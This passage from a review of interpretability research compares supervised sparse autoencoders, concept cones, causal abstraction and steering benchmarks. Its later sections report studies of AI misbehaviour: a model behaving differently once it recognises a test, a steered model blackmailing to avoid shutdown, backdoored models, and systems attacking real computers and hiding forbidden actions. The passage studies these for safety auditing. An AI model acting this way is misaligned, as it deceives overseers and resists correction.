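Training begins with 100 passes over the data as an ordinary SAE, followed by 500 with the additional terms. The probabilities in L_align add up to 1, so raising one slot's probability lowers the others, and the loss treats each input as an example of exactly one listed concept. That would be wrong for the tennis headline, which is about tennis, a decisive victory and England.

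The first test used GPT-2, which the researchers had trained on biographies of 1,000 invented people. The six concepts were the facts a question could ask for: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. In layer 6 of 12, the correct slot was the most active on every test question with familiar wording and on 91% of questions with new wording. In layer 0, the figures were 24% and 17%, and guessing would give 17%. So supervision cannot create a working slot for information the activations do not contain in usable form.

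To change an answer, the researchers added the direction of a different slot to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αaⱼ

For one question about a date of birth, adding the university direction changed the answer from "24, March, 1964" to "Wesleyan University", which was the correct university for that person. Such swaps succeeded 54% of the time at α = 1, 85% at α = 2 and 23% at α = 10. The paper's abstract reports 94.8%, which does not match its main results. At α = 2, three quarters of the failed swaps still produced the right kind of answer, such as a field of study that was the wrong one for that person. Including these, about 96% of swaps changed the kind of fact the model gave.

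The researchers also left out each new term in turn.

| Term left out | Correct slot most active, new wording | Successful swaps at the best α |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 85% |
| L_align | 17% | 5% |
| L_separate | 69% | 5% |
| L_answer | 17% | 72% |

Label match and causal match each occurred without the other. Without L_separate, most slots were active on the right questions but had almost no effect on the answer. Without L_answer, the slots were no better than chance as detectors, but their directions could still change the answer, which required an α of 100.

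L_answer can also cause leakage. The concept "asks about a university" does not specify which university, yet L_answer rewards slots that encode it. But the term ended at about 3.4, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 3% for the right token, so the slots apparently learned little about individual answers.

The second test used two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", with 20 relations and a bank of 100,000 free latents. The model first wrote the mentor's name and then the classmate's. The correct slot was always the most active at both steps, but swapping a relation changed the answer as intended in only 7.9% of cases. An ordinary SAE never exceeded 2.7%, and directions from a linear probe also did worse. Yang and colleagues attribute the low figure to editing a single position in a single layer, when the model's answer also depends on information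 from all the earlier positions.

A third test, with 91 relations from a public database of facts, suggests that the labelling scales reasonably well. The correct slot was the most active in 99% of training cases and 76% of new ones, compared with about 1% for guessing.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the one-to-one match comes from their training objective and need not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information. A working slot shows that the activations contain the concept, but the network may not have a unit for it. Comparing stages of the same network's training reveals more about the network. The correct slot was the most active in 38% of cases early in the two-step model's training and in 100% by the fortieth pass. The slots became reliable well before the model could answer new questions correctly, so the model seems to have separated the relations before it learned to combine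 them.

### Latents that classes share

Like AlignSAE, *SAEmnesia* (2025) assigns one latent to each concept. It uses these supervised latents to erase objects from an image generator. It averaged 91.5% on a standard test of erasing objects without damaging the rest, and improved on earlier results by 28.4% when removing nine objects one after another.

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, let several classes share a latent. While the SAE trains, it also learns a table M, in which Mᵢ꜀ is close to 1 if latent i claims class c and close to 0 if it does not. The total number of claims is limited, so a latent cannot simply claim everything. For an image that activates k latents, the score for class c is

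s꜀ = (1/k) Σ pᵢMᵢ꜀

where pᵢ is about 1 for the active latents and 0 for the rest. If 380 latents are active and 285 of them claim "Siamese cat", the score is 0.75. Training raises the score for the correct class relative to the others. It can do this by changing the table or by changing which latents are active, so the labels shape the dictionary as well as describe it.

The researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on CLIP's representations of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then compared the classes claimed for each latent with those it was associated with on new images, and tested how often the highest-scoring class was correct.

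| Design | Variance explained | Similarity of claims to new data | Class correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 97.3% | 0.41 | 0.2% |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 89.9% | 0.56 | 76.0% |
| ClasSAE | 93.4% | 0.82 | 75.0% |
| ClasSAE, simpler training signal | 91.0% | 0.85 | 78.9% |
| ClasSAE with shuffled labels | 97.7% | 0.02 | 0.1% |

The control with shuffled labels shows that the agreement comes from real classes and not from the method's added components, and that the loss of reconstruction quality comes from the class labels. The ordinary ReLU design classifies slightly better than the main version of ClasSAE, even though it uses no labels during training.

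The researchers also removed latents to see whether this harmed recognition of one class while sparing others. With 20 latents removed, the simpler ClasSAE scored 0.06 and BatchTopK scored 0.45. With 600 removed, ClasSAE scored 0.52 and BatchTopK scored 0.05. The size of the table helps explain this reversal. The table links each latent to 40 classes on average, which makes 655,360 links, or about 655 latents per class. ClasSAE therefore ties "Siamese cat" to a large group of latents, and removing 20 of them barely affects recognition of that class.

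Those latents might not represent parts of a Siamese cat either. The labels apply to whole photographs, so if Siamese cats often sit on sofas, a latent for sofas could be matched to the class and also agree with the labels on new photographs. This is the basketball and orange problem from the first section, and better agreement with class labels does not solve it.

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a language model with named concepts built in from the start, Steerling-8B. Just before it predicts a token, the model rebuilds its internal state as

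h = (sum of named concepts) + (sum of discovered concepts) + residual

Steerling-8B's final layer is linear, so a token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and the residual. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* reports about 33,000 named concepts and 100,000 discovered ones. In *Steerling-8B*, Guide Labs reports that the model beats LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B, two older models of similar size, on the average of seven benchmarks despite using less computation. This suggests that built-in concepts do not have to ruin performance, but Guide Labs' comparison does not show how well the same model would have performed without them.

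A critic of *Steerling-8B* argued in a forum post that training latents to agree with labels could make a model look interpretable even if the named concepts don't drive its decisions. This concern is partly addressed by the linear final layer, which makes every concept's contribution to the score real. But the contribution may not come from what the name describes. For example, if a "tennis" concept also carries information about the article's author, its name would be misleading even though its contribution is exact.

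### Cones of concept directions

Bottleneck models and SAEs seem to be opposites, since people choose the concepts in one and the data determine them in the other. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, argue that both solve the same problem under different constraints. If the rows of a matrix A are a network's activations on many inputs, both methods look for concept strengths Z and concept directions D such that

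A ≈ ZD

An SAE chooses them to rebuild A from a few active latents. A bottleneck chooses directions whose strengths agree with human labels and help predict the answer. This makes the comparison somewhat loose, because a bottleneck's loss has no reconstruction term and the model can ignore anything in A that its task does not require. But in both cases the strengths cannot be negative, so each method can only represent vectors of the form

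α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α_m d_m, with every α at least zero

These vectors form a cone that starts at the origin and spreads out between the directions. Bhalla and colleagues describe SAE reconstructions the same way.

If an SAE has found the concepts people use, its cone should contain the bottleneck's directions. Suppose an SAE has two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A bottleneck direction of (0.8, 0.6) lies inside the cone, because it equals 0.35 times the first plus 0.75 times the second. A direction of (0, 1) lies outside, since reaching it would take a negative amount of the first latent. The closest point in the cone is (0.48, 0.64), which has 64% of that direction's squared length. Rocchi and colleagues call this share coverage and average it over all the bottleneck's directions. They also penalise using many latents.

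Coverage is a seriously flawed test of alignment because an untrained SAE can score far higher than a trained one. In one image model trained on ImageNet, an untrained Top-k SAE had a coverage of 0.91 and a trained one had 0.01. This can happen because directions that are spread out can cover concepts without representing them. For example, three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane have a cone that fills the entire plane, so they cover every possible concept in it. An untrained SAE's random directions are spread out in much the same way, while training concentrates them where the data lie.

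Rocchi and colleagues therefore combine coverage with other measures. For one, they fit a linear map from the SAE's activations to the bottleneck's and calculate R², the share of variance the map explains. In the same image model, R² was 0.76 for the trained SAE and 0.20 for the untrained one. But on bird photographs with another image model, the values were 0.96 and 0.85, so an untrained SAE can also score well. The SAE and the bottleneck agreed much less on which 20 concepts were most active in each image, with an F1 of at most 0.17 for the trained SAEs in these comparisons. The SAEs thus contained much of the information in the human concepts, but their individual latents seldom matched those concepts.

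The researchers found the best compromise with dictionaries about twice the size of the activation vector. Larger dictionaries improved coverage and R², but their individual latents matched less well, as expected from feature splitting. The bottleneck is also an imperfect reference because its directions can leak, so a poor match is not always the SAE's fault.

### Testing a human account of a computation

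Cones compare directions, whereas causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network computes its answer the way a person would. The analyst writes a human account of the task as a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for calculating each one from others, and then searches for activations that could hold each variable's value. To test a candidate, the analyst copies those activations from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). If the network follows the human account, its output should change exactly as the account predicts. Méloux and colleagues used this kind of test on their small XOR networks.

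Suppose the task is to total an order with two items, priced a and b, and a delivery charge c. The human account is to calculate a subtotal S = a + b and then add c. An invented network has two neurons and computes

n₁ = S + 3c

n₂ = S − c

output = (n₁ + n₂)/2

This always gives the right total, since the two neurons add up to 2S + 2c.

| Order | a, b, c | S | n₁ | n₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
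| Base | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 15 | −1 | 7 |
| Source | 5, 1, 2 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

Putting the source's subtotal into the base order should give 6 + 4 = 10. Copying n₁ from the source gives (12 − 1)/2 = 5.5, and copying n₂ gives (15 + 4)/2 = 9.5, so neither neuron alone holds the subtotal. The subtotal S is a combination of the two neurons, (n₁ + 3n₂)/4, and c is another, (n₁ − n₂)/4. If the analyst sets the first combination to 6 and leaves the second at 4, the neurons become n₁ = 18 and n₂ = 2. The output is then 10, so the interchange succeeds.

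The test can also show that an account is wrong. Suppose someone thinks the network first adds b and c. Orders of 1, 2, 4 and 2, 1, 4 produce the same values of n₁ and n₂, but b + c is 6 in the first order and 5 in the second. Therefore, no combination of n₁ and n₂ can represent b + c.

The main objection is that a flexible enough search can fit almost any account to a network. In another network, three neurons copy a, b and c, and the output adds them in one step. But the analyst can describe its state by a + b, a and c instead of a, b and c. Changing a + b from 3 to 6 while holding a = 1 and c = 4 makes b equal to 5, and the output is 10, as the human account predicts. For the rival account, the source has b + c = 3, so the predicted total is 1 + 3 = 4. Holding a and c fixed makes b equal to −1, and the output is 4. The network passes both tests although it never calculates either subtotal.

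This search used only simple weighted sums. The problem gets much worse if the analyst allows arbitrary functions. If every input produces a different activation, a sufficiently complex function can identify the input, calculate any variable the analyst chooses, and look up an activation that gives the predicted output. The analyst then attributes to the network a calculation that the function performed.

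Analysts can guard against this by restricting the search to a few directions, testing on inputs that the search did not use, and running the same search on an untrained network. They should also test rival accounts, since passing the test means little if the rivals pass too. AlignSAE's swaps are a looser test than an interchange because they add a chosen amount of a direction instead of copying a value from another run. A proper interchange would copy the slot activations from a question about one person's university into a question about another person's birth date. The model should then name the second person's university.

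### Concepts that nobody listed

Like tests against human labels, all these methods can confirm only concepts that someone thought to list. An analyst listing concepts for the modular addition network would probably have included remainders and carrying, but not cosines. A poor result can still be informative, as it was for the black and white stones in the Othello network, but someone still had to think of the better concept.

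Writing a long list of concepts also takes a lot of work. Guide Labs uses software to divide documents into passages and tag them, merges the tags into a library of concepts, and trains another model to apply them to more text. This makes 33,000 concepts feasible, but it again raises the question of who checks the labels. If the labeling model tags every mention of lying as "deception", the feature trained on those labels will detect lying as a topic rather than deception by the language model being trained.

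AlignSAE's free bank and Steerling's discovered concepts are meant to hold what the list of named concepts leaves out. They let the SAE reconstruct activations without forcing everything into the named slots, and analysts can examine them for concepts that should have been on the list. But free latents have no names, so they need the same automated descriptions and tests as ordinary SAE latents. They can also split, absorb one another and change between training runs.

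L_separate also does not ensure that a named concept stays in its slot, because it removes only correlation. Suppose a slot's activation is 0, 1 or 2 equally often, and a free latent is active only when the slot is at 1. Their correlation is zero, even though the slot's value determines whether the free latent is active. Mahinpei and colleagues found this problem in a design that removes correlations between concepts. They could still predict each concept from latents assigned to others.

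One could test how well the bank works by leaving a known concept off the list. For example, one could train AlignSAE on the biographies with slots for only five of the six facts, then check whether a free latent comes to represent the sixth, whether this happens in every training run, and whether adding that latent's direction changes the model's answer. The missing fact might instead be spread over many free latents, or it might leak into the five named slots, as the missing property did in the bottleneck experiment.

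## What practical use shows about the match

If a latent represents deception, a developer should be able to use it to flag deceptive transcripts and to make a model more or less deceptive. How well features do at such tasks is therefore evidence of how well they match concepts. The developer can compare the latent with a probe trained on labelled examples or with a request in the prompt. The evidence is indirect, because a latent that matches the concept may do poorly if the steering is too strong or too weak, and one that doesn't may do well by tracking something that usually accompanies the concept.

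### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE latents with other methods on 500 concepts. The concepts came from automated descriptions of latents in Google's published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to match it. GPT-4o-mini wrote answers containing each concept, and the Gemma models' own answers to ordinary instructions served as examples without it. Methods that learn from labels had 144 examples per concept. The test used about 72 others, including some that used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about tennis, this could be a passage about a court of law.

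The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One of the simplest methods, difference in means, uses the direction

a = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

and scores a text by the dot product of its activations with a.

For steering, each method had to bring the concept into the model's answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, on how well it followed the instruction, and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers tried 14 settings, chose the best on half of the instructions, and scored it on the other half.

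| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

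### Why latents were poor detectors

Latents chosen by their descriptions were much worse at detecting concepts than difference in means. But choosing latents from the same dictionaries with labelled examples closed about 90% of the gap. The dictionaries usually contained a latent that tracked the concept fairly well, but its description often didn't match the concept. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result at least partly to the descriptions, which tend to name individual words and miss more abstract ideas.

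A classifier that only counted words, with no access to the network, scored 0.914, almost the same as the 0.917 for the better-chosen latents, which is a reason not to make too much of their score. One model wrote the examples with the concept and another wrote most of those without it, so a method could score well partly by picking up differences in vocabulary. The latents were also chosen from dictionaries of about 16,000. Korznikov and colleagues found that in a large dictionary some latent will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A comparison with an untrained SAE would show how much of the 0.917 comes from this.

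A classifier is less likely to do well by luck on text unlike its training examples. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had predicted that SAE probes, which are classifiers that use a few latents instead of the raw activations, would keep working on such text. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe should rely on the concept itself and not on incidental properties of the training examples. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in December 2025, reports that this prediction was largely false. The team had similarly poor results when it used SAEs for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model.

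Feature absorption may explain part of this failure. For example, the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", although a linear probe classifies the word correctly. An SAE probe can correct for this by also using the "short" latent, but only if the labelled examples include that word. New text will contain other exceptions that the SAE probe has not learned.

If this explanation is right, the failure is evidence about the latents rather than the network, because the activations already contained the information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda reached a similar conclusion when they edited GPT-2's activations with directions computed from labels.

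### Why a good detector can steer badly

In AxBench, the linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the latents. Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering. A low steering score is therefore weak evidence that a direction is unrelated to its concept.

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best direction for adding it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network has two coordinates. The first is t + n, where t is 1 on texts about tennis and 0 on others, and n measures how formal the text is. The second is n alone. The best detector of tennis is the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second coordinate from the first and leaves exactly t. But adding (1, −1) to the activations also lowers n by 1, so the text becomes less formal as well as more about tennis. The direction (1, 0), which difference in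 means would find if formality were unrelated to tennis, is a worse detector, but adding it changes only t. SAEs allow for this difference, since the encoder weights that detect a concept need not equal the decoder direction that adds it.

ReFT-r1 also uses a single direction for each concept, but it was much better than the latents at steering, so the limit of one direction does not explain why the latents did badly. However, ReFT-r1 is trained to find directions that make the model produce the example answers, and such a direction may include anything besides the concept that makes those answers likely. The success of prompting is even weaker evidence about the match, because a prompt acts through the whole network. A latent could correspond perfectly to tennis and still be a less effective way to get an answer about tennis than a prompt asking for one.

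Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They selected and labelled latents with a supervised procedure and came close to LoRA's steering performance on the benchmark. Even when they used only the parts of the procedure that interpret latents, the effects of the selected latents matched their labels surprisingly well. This supports the idea that the dictionaries contained useful directions that had been mislabelled. However, the need for supervision removes some of the appeal of SAEs, which were supposed to make it unnecessary.

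Jørgensen and Hansen also present evidence, contrary to an earlier study, that steering may succeed even when more than a very small number of latents are active. If so, successful steering does not show that sparsity separated the concepts.

### Two features for "green"

Testing every candidate feature by steering takes a lot of work, so it would help to know in advance which ones will have the intended effect. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic tried to predict this from the later features that each feature influences. They began with two features that were active on the word "green" and promoted green-related tokens. Both were active when the prompt asked for the colour of grass. Turning one down changed the answer from green to red, while turning the other down had no effect.

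To find out why, the researchers ranked each feature's connections to later features, giving more weight to pairs that are active together on real text. This gives little weight to connections that are never used, the kind Turner and colleagues had warned about. The feature that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours in different languages and in code, including one that makes the model output "green". The other feature was connected to features for hexadecimal codes, which web pages use to specify colours. When the prompt asked for the hexadecimal value of green, turning down this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

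Matching by label would name both features "green", but one affects the colour's name and the other its numerical code. Any web designer would recognise this distinction, though it wasn't obvious from either feature's strongest examples.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, of which only one changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to have this effect. The score is

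(rank of the correct feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so it is 0 if the correct feature comes first, 1 if it comes last, and 0.5 on average for guessing.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the strongest examples, the model did little better than guessing. In a group of five, the full information would improve the correct feature's average rank only modestly, from about 2.8 to about 2.4. The researchers tested only ten groups and deliberately chose ones whose features were hard to tell apart, so the result does not mean that examples are usually uninformative. But an auditor who searches a dictionary for "deception" will often get such a group, with several features whose descriptions all seem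 to fit.

### Neurons as detectors and for steering

If SAE training causes many of these problems, the network's own neurons might do better. Shone and Dunlap tested this on open models. For each task, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons based on the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions, and the words they promote according to the J-lens. Neither the neurons nor the selection needed training on labelled examples.

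The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods. This difference between detection and steering fits the researchers' earlier finding that a neuron's effects are often simpler than the list of texts that activate it. For example, the "John" neuron reliably promotes the name, but it would be a poor detector of questions about the Bible because it is also active on questions about software.

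Trained classifiers also have an advantage that has little to do with concepts, because they can learn what a particular group of labellers counted as harmful. People disagree about what is harmful, so a neuron or latent that responded to a reasonable concept of harm would be marked wrong wherever its boundary differed from the labellers'. The gap in performance between a unit and a classifier therefore partly measures how arbitrary the labels are.

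Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models with deliberately created faults, including backdoors, in which a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in many other situations. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours and indicated that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. If that holds generally, descriptions of a base model's neurons remain useful after further training, whereas a newly trained dictionary may contain different latents.

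In another test, the neurons helped the two researchers examine models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model can give the same wrong answers whether the knowledge is hidden or gone. Distinguishing the two cases is useful, and it did not require every neuron to match a human concept exactly.

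### Leads from investigations of Claude models

Investigators can also start with strange behaviour and use features to look for its cause. Anthropic did this in November 2025 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions, each with two options, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompt also stated that the user intended to do harm.

The researchers traced the errors to attention. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, and the resulting scores determine how much information it takes from each position. Harm-detection features affected the keys and refusal features affected the queries, which together lowered the score of the correct answer, so the relevant heads no longer attended to it.

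To check this account, the researchers weakened a single feature labeled as refusal, and accuracy rose to 93% (about 120 of the 129 questions). This is strong evidence that the feature contributes to the errors. The evidence that it represents refusal is less direct, because the model was giving wrong answers, not declining to answer. If the label is right, weakening the feature should also make the model refuse less often when someone openly asks for help with something harmful.

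In a second case, SAEs did not beat a plain steering vector, although one hope for them had been that they would find cleaner directions for concepts. Google DeepMind recounts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests before release, because it had become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic's team computed the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this vector from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

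The vector's name is also open to question, because two prompts can differ in tone and vocabulary as well as in whether they describe a test, and the difference between their activations includes all of this. Subtracting a large vector might also disturb the model and make it behave badly. Google DeepMind regards ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty here. One control is to subtract unrelated vectors of the same length. If this raised the rate of bad behavior just as much, we could conclude little about evaluation awareness from the original result. In the later audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used independent methods to check the evidence from natural language autoencoders about the same concept.

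The third case uses the connections between features. Anthropic placed Claude Haiku 4.5 in a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Haiku 4.5 usually recognises this as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Several features looked as if they represented desperation, but the connections of only one suggested that it was involved in acting on desperation. The others were connected to features for discussing it. Turning up that one feature made the model use blackmail, and none of the others had this effect.

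The researchers made a prediction from the connections and then confirmed it by steering, which is stronger evidence than an explanation found afterwards. But a feature for ruthlessness or for ignoring rules could also have led to blackmail. To separate these from desperation, one could turn the feature up in situations where there is no rule to break and see whether the model pleads for more time or tries things that are unlikely to work. The experiment also does not show that the feature is active when a model blackmails someone without steering.

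### What SAEs are good for

Nanda (2025) reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) worked well for his team at Google DeepMind when researchers did not know what was happening in a model and wanted hypotheses. When they already knew which concept to detect or change, linear probes and steering vectors did better. Most of the results above fit this distinction. Google DeepMind's examples of what SAEs have helped find include features for whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, signs that a model plans ahead, and a goal that one group of researchers had hidden in a model for another group to discover.

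One would expect this if many latents match concepts only roughly. Suppose a latent is active on 40% of the texts that reveal a hidden goal, and 90% of the texts that activate it reveal the goal. Anyone who reads a few of the texts that activate it will see the pattern. But a detector that relies on this latent would miss the other 60% of the texts that reveal the goal. People can also discard a bad lead after a few experiments, whereas a monitor acts on its errors automatically.

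An SAE latent can still be useful when a probe detects a known concept better, because the latent can suggest concepts that investigators had not thought to probe for. But a useful lead is not evidence that the latent precisely matches a human concept, since a vague or partly wrong label can still lead an investigator to the right transcripts.

### Why two teams changed course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. One reason that bears on the match with human concepts was the failed prediction about SAE probes. Another was that SAEs still reconstruct activations with a significant error, which the team said showed no sign of going away. Some of what a network represents therefore has no latent, so even perfect labels for every latent would leave part of each activation unexplained.

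When researchers remove one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which is called self-repair. This makes matches between features and human concepts harder to test, because a feature can contribute to an answer in normal use but appear to have no effect when researchers turn it off. A failed intervention is therefore weaker evidence against a match than a successful one is for it.

The team's other reasons concern time, cost and opportunity. Its priority is to prepare for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), and it wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It gives particular weight to the chance that such AI is only two to five years away. It also notes that newer models show more of the behaviour that worries safety researchers, so researchers can now study that behaviour directly.

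The team gave SAEs a lower priority partly because of the resources they require. For months it had judged SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, and it now thinks it learned little from this because nobody knew how much error was acceptable for any practical purpose. It concluded that SAEs did not seem useful enough to justify the resources the field was putting into them, not that they were useless, since a method can recover real concepts and still require more resources than a probe that works well enough for the task.

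Anthropic's team gave different reasons a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long focused mainly on understanding networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing a model's cognition at different levels of abstraction.

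One reason is that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and developers need to find out why and explain it publicly.

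These reasons make interpretability more urgent and raise the standard that a match between features and human concepts has to meet, but they don't imply that the match is any better or worse than before. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A roughly correct feature label can help investigators decide which transcripts to read first. But if a developer tells the public that its model knew it was attacking a real company, the feature behind that claim must distinguish knowing this from processing text about real companies.
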